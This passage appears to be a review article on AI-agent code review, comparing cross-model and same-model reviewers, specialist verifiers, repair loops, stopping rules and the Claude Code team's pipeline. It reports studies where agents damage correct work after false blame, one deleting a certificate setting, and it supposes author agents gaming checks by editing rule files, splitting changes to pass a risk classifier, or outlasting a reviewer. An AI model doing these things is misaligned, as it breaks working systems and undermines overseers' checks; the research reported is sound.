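Xiang and colleagues compared the two mixed pairings directly and found no significant difference. Of the 18 tasks on which the outcomes differed, Codex's drafts with Claude's review did better on 13 and Claude's drafts with Codex's review did better on 5 (adjusted p = 0.144). The experiment establishes that review helped Codex's drafts and harmed Claude's, but not that one mixed pipeline produces better programs than the other, so it does not show that Claude should always review Codex.

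The experiment also can't show that a different model is better at noticing an author's mistakes, because Claude was both a different model from Codex and a stronger one. Codex's drafts gained a net 21 tasks from Claude's review and 15 from Codex's own. The six-task difference could be due to Claude's different blind spots or to its greater skill. On Claude's drafts, Codex did worse as a reviewer than Claude did. If using a different model were enough, both mixed pairings should have gained.

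Differences in model strength explain most of the pattern. Codex wrote 33 failing drafts, so a capable reviewer had plenty to repair. Claude wrote only 10, and each reviewer repaired three of them. The reviewers differed in how many working drafts they broke. Codex broke 12% of Claude's working drafts and 7% of its own, while Claude broke 6% of Codex's and 3% of its own. A weaker reviewer with few faulty drafts to repair has many chances to break working ones. Xiang and colleagues say that their design can't separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of the gap in skill. Separating them would require two equally strong models with different weaknesses.

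A review can break a working program. For one problem, Claude's draft found running medians with a sorted list and passed every test, but Codex replaced the list with a different data structure and the new version failed. Helpful reviews tended to correct one detail and leave the rest alone, although Xiang and colleagues didn't count how often each reviewer rewrote a program. One repair didn't involve a bug at all, because Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading Codex's answer.

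The reviewer would probably have done less harm if it could only report findings, because Claude could have rejected mistaken ones. Running the project's tests might also have exposed a bad rewrite. The instructions didn't include a step for the reviewer to decide whether the draft needed changing before it wrote the final version. Xiang and colleagues suggest trying that next.

Each additional task solved cost about $1.40 with Claude reviewing Codex and $0.95 with Codex reviewing itself. But Claude working alone solved two more tasks than Claude reviewing Codex, at about half the cost. A team that can use the stronger model as its author should do that before paying for it as a reviewer.

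### Specialist reviewers

A team can give each reviewer a speciality, such as security or performance, instead of changing the model, in the hope that the reviewers catch different bugs. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for this design and presents CodeX-Verify, a system built on it.

The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let *B* be whether a program has a bug, and let *A*₁ to *A*ₙ be what the reviewers report. Rajan's theorem states that

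*I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *B*) > *I*(*A*ᵢ; *B*)

for any single reviewer *i*, so all the reports together reveal more about the bug than any one of them. The theorem assumes that at least two reviewers are informative and that their reports are conditionally independent. This means that among buggy programs, one reviewer's report reveals nothing about another's, and the same is true among correct programs.

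Extra reports can't reduce the available information, whether or not the reviewers are conditionally independent. Conditional independence would guarantee that another informative reviewer adds something new, but that assumption is in doubt. If some bugs are hard for every reviewer to find, then when one reviewer reports nothing about a buggy program, the others are more likely to report nothing too. Rajan reported low correlations between the reviewers' scores, from 0.05 to 0.25, but acknowledged that these don't establish conditional independence. A reviewer that produced random scores would also have a low correlation with the others.

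The theorem also covers only the information in the reports, and some of that information can be lost when the reports are combined into a verdict. For example, if one careful reviewer and three careless ones can each block a change, the verdict may be worse than the careful reviewer's alone.

Rajan tested CodeX-Verify on 99 short programs, 71 of them faulty. Its four specialists, covering correctness, security, performance and style, were sets of fixed rules about the code's structure and contents, not language models. The system caught 54 of the faulty programs (76.1%) but also rejected 14 of the 28 correct ones (50%). Three of these false alarms came from treating `import os`, which loads a standard part of Python, as dangerous. The system judged 68.7% of the programs correctly, but rejecting every program would have scored 71.7% because so many were faulty. With the same error rates,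 if only 10 programs in 100 were faulty, about 14% of CodeX-Verify's rejections would be right.

Rajan tested every combination of the four specialists on 29 of the programs, and the correctness specialist alone scored 75.9%, higher than the full team. The paper's main evidence for specialists was that average accuracy rose from 32.8% with one specialist to 72.4% with all four, but the average for one is low because it includes three specialists that caught almost nothing alone. The performance and style specialists caught no faulty programs, and the security specialist caught one of 24.

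| Specialists | Combinations that include correctness | Average accuracy, all combinations | Average accuracy, combinations with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 32.8% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 47.7% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 61.2% | 73.6% |
| 4 | 1 of 1 | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The overall average rises because larger teams are more likely to include the one useful specialist. Among teams that already include it, average accuracy falls slightly as other specialists are added. With only 29 programs, a fall of this size could be due to chance, but the averages show no sign of the claimed benefit.

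Rajan nevertheless concludes that combining specialists works, but accepts that the security and style specialists add noise when the aim is to find bugs in general. The best pair, correctness and performance, scored 79.3%, judging only one more program correctly than the correctness specialist alone.

Giving one language model several roles changes only the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues found that different prompts hardly changed where a model failed, although none of their prompts assigned a role. Telling a model that it is a security expert may change where it looks, but doesn't give it new knowledge.

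Specialists can still be useful when they have different evidence or different tasks. A security reviewer with a vulnerability scanner and a performance reviewer with timing measurements can each find faults that the other can't. Dividing a long list of checks can also help, as when Trail of Bits gives each requirement its own agent. A team should compare such a group with one general reviewer that has the same tools and total budget, since otherwise the group may do better only because it has a larger budget.

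### The dispute over same-model review

In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (October 2026), a developer who writes as paddo criticises the Claude Code team's review process because every reviewer in it is Claude. paddo argues that if Claude has a blind spot, five copies of Claude share it. In paddo's own pipeline, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews each change after Claude does. Claude then checks the second reviewer's findings against the code and discards those that seem wrong.

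Between September 20 and October 27, paddo's logs recorded 51 second-model reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of these, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. Codex and Grok separately found a bug that counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another bug let one user read a different user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

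The log shows that a Claude review can miss serious bugs, but it is weak evidence that finding them required a different model. The 29 reviews covered only about 10 changes, and 12 of the reviews were of a single pull request. Some commits landed between Claude's review and the other model's, so some of the bugs may have been new. Claude had reviewed at a medium effort setting. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them. Claude also decided which findings were real.

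The largest gap is that nobody ran Claude a second time on the same changes for comparison. Another Claude review might have found many of the same bugs. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adding more critics using the same model also raised the success rate. paddo calls the log "a signal, not a benchmark".

paddo's tests on past changes from a working codebase are more relevant. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to the user in four runs at four different effort levels, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. These are failures in writing code rather than reviewing it, and paddo picked out the examples. But the errors are systematic, so running the same model again doesn't remove them. On one other change, no model from any company succeeded.

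The case for same-model review is that a fresh context removes enough of the correlation between the coder's errors and the reviewer's. *Code Review & Test Time Compute* (2026), a summary of posts by Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, reports his view that one agent can introduce a bug and another running the same model can find it, much as a colleague may notice what a programmer has missed. Cherny recommends several "uncorrelated context windows". Results from Xiang and colleagues support the idea that a model can catch its own mistakes in a fresh context, since Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failing drafts in a new session. But separate sessions aren't statistically uncorrelated. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs from one model shared so many failures that voting achieved only about a quarter of its possible benefit.

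The Claude Code team also has other agents vote on each finding before anyone sees it. Voting deals with false alarms, while paddo's complaint is about faults that no Claude reviewer reports. Running several reviewers in parallel does help with missed faults, but only those the model notices in some of its runs. If it notices a fault half the time, four independent runs will catch it about 94% of the time.

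According to Wang, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled between June and September, while the share that had to be reverted fell by more than 40%. The process also includes tests, human approval for riskier changes and a gradual release, so these figures don't isolate the effect of Claude's reviews. They suggest that a team can run a sound process without a second company's model, though a second model might still find more problems.

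To find out which second reviewer would help more on its own code, a team can collect past bugs and give the changes that introduced them to three reviewers: its present one, a second session of the same model, and a different model. Suppose the present reviewer misses 10 of 50 bugs. If the second session also misses 10, including 8 of the same ones, then 16% of the bugs get past both reviewers, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.75. If the different model misses 10 but only 4 are the same, 8% get past both and the correlation is 0.25. The different model would then catch six of the bugs that the present reviewer missed, and the second session would catch two. The team should also run all three reviewers on changes with no known bugs, because a reviewer that rejects every change would catch all ten of the missed bugs.

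## From a finding to a merged change

A finding improves the code only if someone acts on it correctly. The author agent first checks whether the finding is right. If the finding is right, the agent revises the code, and the tests and the reviewer run again on the new version. If it is wrong, the agent should leave the code alone and reply with evidence, such as the line that already prevents the fault.

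*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a `/ship` command that hands this work to Claude Code. The agent opens the pull request, reviews it and fixes the findings it judges valid. It then monitors the pull request for up to seven days, looking for failed checks, conflicts with other changes and new comments. If the user tells it to read comments from another company's review bot, it treats them as claims to check against the code. It won't commit edits to rule files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which makes it harder for an author agent to remove a finding by changing the rule.

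An author agent that judges findings can filter out false alarms, but it can also dismiss a correct finding. A pipeline should therefore keep each finding open until a new check confirms the repair or someone else accepts the author agent's objection. Anthropic's review service doesn't respond to replies, but if a team has it review every update, it closes a comment thread once the fault is gone.

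Each repair also makes earlier test results and approvals out of date, because they apply only to the version that was checked. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) treats having up-to-date results as a condition of reliable repair, along with preserving what already works and knowing when to stop.

### How a correct finding leads to a wrong repair

Suppose a verifier reports that `apply_discount` returns −6 for a cart worth 4 and a discount code worth 10. The author agent agrees and changes the function's last line.

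```python
    return max(cart.total, 0)
```

The function now returns 0, and the corrected `test_discounted_total_is_correct` passes. But line 8 has already stored −6 in `cart.total`. If the payment page reads the total from the cart, the shop still owes the customer money. The new check has to cover `cart.total` as well as the returned value.

The author agent could instead put the floor inside `price_calculator.subtract`. That would correct the stored total but could break the shop's refund program if that program uses `subtract` to work out what the shop owes. A reviewer that sees only the diff would see no sign of the new fault.

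The discarded exception is just as easy to repair badly. If the author agent deletes the `try` and `except` lines, a broken log stops the function with an error, as the house rule intends, but only after the function has lowered the total. A customer who goes back to the cart and pays still gets the discount with no record of it, which is the fault the repair was meant to remove.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found similar mistakes in repairs to real software. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex security holes. A repair succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Few succeeded, and many closed only some of the routes or added a guard that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose hard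 cases and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so ordinary review findings should be easier to repair.

### Repairs that damage good work

A false finding is more dangerous because any edit it prompts changes code that already works. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how agents respond to false blame on 365 tasks in six domains. Each task began with correct work, which the agent had either just completed or inherited with records supporting it. The agent then saw a message or file that wrongly attributed a later problem to the work, without naming a remedy. The facts that would have disproved the accusation were in an outside system that the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

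In one task, a manager blamed a website's certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed but deleted the setting anyway, which cut off secure access to the site. Mao and colleagues measured such damage by replaying a fixed set of later events, in this case 60 secure connections, and counting the failures.

They tested 14 models in Claude Code. The table shows six of them. A model judge decided whether the agent had accepted the blame.

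| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

The best models seldom accepted the blame, but they often changed the work anyway. Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence supporting the work and then damaged it in 11.5% of its runs, which was more than half of the runs in which it did damage. Thirteen of the 14 models used the evidence less when they had just finished the work themselves, which is an author agent's usual position when a review arrives. The average damage was about the same whether or not they had just done the work.

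These rates probably overstate the danger from a finding that the author agent can test. The agent can run `apply_discount` on a cart worth 4, whereas Mao and colleagues deliberately used accusations that no local check could settle. The closest equivalent to those accusations in the shop is a claim about `already_used`, which belongs to the separate accounts service.

Simple safeguards greatly reduced the damage. Without any, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 damaged the work in 41.9% of runs, averaged over four coding tools. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent undid verified work cut this to 13.2%. A gate that held back destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed the action again, cut it to 11.9%, and a version that switched on only when the agent seemed to be giving in cut it to 10.8%. However, every accusation in the benchmark was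 false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly, and the experiment doesn't measure how many necessary repairs the safeguards would block.

Models can also break working code when no one has told them it is wrong. Kim (2026), in *Understanding Regression in Code Self-Refinement*, studied models that revise their code without running it. According to Farrag's summary, this can introduce failures into code that already passes its tests. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) measured the effect with seven models on three sets of Python exercises. Each model revised the same first draft in two ways. In Self-Refine, it criticised and rewrote the draft without running it. In Self-Debug, it also saw the results of running the code.

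| Method | Combinations of model and exercise set that improved | Combinations that got worse | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 4 of 21 | 16 of 21 | −8.1 points |
| Self-Debug | 16 of 21 | None | +9.6 points |

Self-Refine repaired some drafts but often broke more than it repaired. Studies from 2023 had already found that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Reviewers' rewrites have done similar harm in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues and among the fixes that Farrag tested on correct programs.

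The damage can be large when most of the code already works. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) had five models update 100 old WordPress files to a newer version of PHP without running the code. Before the update, 83 of the files passed every check. Each model broke between 32 and 51 working files and repaired at most 10, while a rule-based tool broke 7 and repaired 6. Most of the failed checks came from files that no longer loaded, which running them would have revealed.

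Running the tests protects only the behaviour they cover. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what its code will do when it runs. When the model revised its solutions, it broke 1.2% of them according to the public tests but 5.0% according to the private ones. On both sets, it still repaired more solutions than it broke.

### Why a review loop may not end

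Repeating review and repair until the reviewer finds nothing may never end. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review in a single night.

A reviewer can keep reporting faults that predate the change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team found that its reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. In a large codebase, a reviewer can find such faults almost indefinitely, and each fix brings more old code into the diff.

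A reviewer may also find something wrong with correct code in almost every round, and each needless round risks breaking the code. If it does so with probability *q*, independently each time, the average number of rounds needed to get a clean review is 1/(1 − *q*). When *q* is 70%, as for the reviewer with 20 requirements to check, a correct change needs 3.3 rounds on average, and about a third of correct changes still have an objection after three rounds.

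Repairs can create new faults. If each repair introduces an average of 0.3 new faults, removing six faults takes about 6/(1 − 0.3), or 8.6, repairs. If each repair introduces one new fault on average, the loop makes no progress. paddo describes a pull request in which round after round of review found more bugs in how the program handled refunds. Many were real, and paddo suspects some came from the previous round's repairs.

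Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens when models try to fix the same programs repeatedly and nothing checks the results. The models regularly reported bugs in correct programs, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. If those rates stayed constant, more than half of the programs would eventually be faulty. With a damage rate *d* and a repair rate *r* per round, the faulty share settles where new damage equals new repairs:

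faulty share = *d* / (*d* + *r*)

For example, if each round broke 6% of correct programs and repaired 4% of faulty ones, the faulty share would approach 60%, no matter how few were faulty at the start.

Mahon also found that the model often cycled between adding and removing the same change. This could easily happen to `apply_discount`. In one round, the reviewer objects that the code discards the log's exception, so the author agent lets the exception stop the sale. In the next round, the reviewer objects that a broken log now prevents customers from buying, so the author agent catches the exception again. The agents can't settle this by reviewing the code, because the shop has to decide whether to refuse a sale it can't record.

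Even when a loop ends, the last clean review may be weak evidence. VirtusLab's *Review shifts* cites a benchmark, MCR-Bench, in which models became worse at detecting defects over successive rounds. A clean sixth round could therefore mean either that the code has improved or that the reviewer is missing more defects.

### When to stop

Teams can stop a loop with four kinds of rule, and each gives something up.

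| Rule | How it works | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | Only findings above a set severity send the change back | Minor repairs, and serious faults that the reviewer rated too low |
| Limit on rounds | The loop ends after a fixed number | Repairs that needed one more round |
| Evidence for each finding | The reviewer must show a failing input, or a written rule and the line that breaks it | Faults that are hard to reproduce, such as two orders racing to use one code |
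| Referral to a person | Someone with authority decides | Speed, and some of the time that automation was meant to save |

Limiting the number of rounds probably gives up little improvement. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, three models tried to repair failing programs up to ten times. The first attempt produced 53% of the total improvement. Between 38% and 49% of the runs that never succeeded produced the same wrong program ten times. An ordinary program can detect this repetition, and the cycles that Mahon describes, by comparing each version with earlier ones. In tests of small models, *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that repeated revision did more harm than good unless the loop stopped early.

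The limit also needs a rule for findings still open when it is reached. If the change merges anyway, an author agent can get a bad change through by outlasting the reviewer. If the change stays blocked, one false finding can block it permanently. Referring the dispute to a person avoids both problems, provided that the person receives the disputed finding and its evidence rather than a transcript of 50 rounds. According to paddo, the Claude Code team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. That makes sense when repairs keep exposing related faults, because the design may be at fault.

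A pipeline should also save the last version that passed its tests. If a repair breaks something that used to work, an ordinary program can restore that version before another agent tries to fix the faulty repair.

### The Claude Code team's process

The process Wang described in October 2026 combines the review with other checks. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, possibly the author, and with no rise in reversals or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. The rates of reversals and incidents show whether the time saved on review is being spent on repairs instead.

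A change goes through these steps:

1. **Before the pull request.** Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter. A second agent then reviews the diff.
2. **Required checks.** CI repeats the linting and type checks, tests the program on several platforms and packages it.
3. **Code review.** Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the service ranks those that survive.
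4. **Security review.** This is a separate pass. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. **Approval by risk.** A classifier reads the change and decides whether it needs approval from no one, one person or two people.
6. **Merge queue.** The checks run again with the change applied to the latest version of the codebase, since another change may have altered something it depends on.
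7. **Gradual release.** The new code usually starts behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, followed by users who receive the latest version and then those on the slower, stable version.
8. **Recovery.** The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, repair the fault in a further change or reverse the original one.

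Unlike the review service that Anthropic sells, this process lets a finding block a merge, so a false alarm delays the change until someone clears it. The vote on each finding and the three-round limit help reduce these delays. The team also turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and paddo reports that the team drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the score.

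The classifier can't waive human approval for changes to billing, the automatic updater or the CI configuration, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. If the shop copied this rule, any change to `apply_discount` would need human approval, however harmless it looked, because the function sets what customers pay.

Risk tiers can change how people submit their work. VirtusLab reports that a classifier at the online retailer Zalando approved 33% of pull requests automatically and contributed to a 20–40% cut in delivery time. But engineers learned to split their changes so that each piece scored as low-risk. An author agent told to get its work merged quickly might do the same. A team can guard against this by having the classifier score related pull requests together.

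### What the results can and can't establish

Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that were later reversed fell by over 40%. This is good evidence that the process as a whole can handle more volume, but several things besides the reviewing agents could have lowered the share of reversals.

The comparison is between two periods, with no matching group of changes that went without agent review. The author agents probably improved too, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. Better tests, different work or smaller pull requests could also have lowered the rate. If an agent splits a large change containing one fault into four small ones, the share of faulty pull requests falls from 100% to 25%, although the code is no better.

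Reversals also undercount bad changes, because the original change stays merged if engineers turn off a flag or repair the fault in a later change. Wider use of flags could therefore reduce reversals without reducing faults. Changes merged in late September had less time to cause problems before the results appeared on October 15.

A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer reversals. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in the first period and reversed 5% of them, or 50. If merges then doubled and the rate fell by 40%, the team would reverse 3% of 2,000, or 60. The team could isolate the reviewer's effect by running it on every change but hiding its findings on a random sample of low-risk ones, then comparing the faults found later in the two groups.

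### Overreliance and lost understanding

A clean review from an agent can make people less careful, so adding a useful reviewer can let more faults through. As an invented example, suppose a person who reads closely misses 50% of faults and a reviewing agent misses 60%. If their misses are independent and the person keeps reading closely, 30% of faults get past both. But if a clean review leads the person to skim and miss 90%, 54% get past both, slightly more than the person would have missed alone.

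The Claude Code team doesn't expect any single check to catch everything. Wang presents the process as a series of layers, each of which misses some problems, with rollback for those that get through them all. This is a strong defence against faults that show up quickly and that the team can undo, but rollback helps much less with other faults. If `apply_discount` paid money to customers for a week, restoring the old code would stop further payments but wouldn't recover the money. Rollback also can't make leaked data private again.

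Critics also worry about who will understand the code. InfoQ highlights the team's position that nobody needs a complete mental model of the codebase. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) accepts that many teams already work with partial knowledge, but disputes that nobody needs more. According to the article, the team's answer is that Claude can explain any part of the code when someone needs it. But the same model may also have written and reviewed that part. If it misunderstood a requirement each time, its explanation would match the code and both would be wrong.

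Vaughan (2026), in *3,100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, cites a controlled trial by Anthropic in which developers' comprehension dropped by 17% when they accepted an agent's output without engaging with it. The trial supports the concern that developers will understand less of their code if agents review it, though it measured passive acceptance of code and not the long-term effect of handing over review. Developers who question the agent and test its explanations may keep more of their understanding.

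The team also has a rule, "You land it, you own it", which keeps a person responsible for each merged change. The rule gives that person a reason to understand the change but not the time to do so, and the team is trying to save time at this volume. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani suggests basing the amount of review on how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A classifier that scores only the possible harm would leave out the other two factors. A low-risk change may still deserve a human reader if ten people will have to maintain that code for years.
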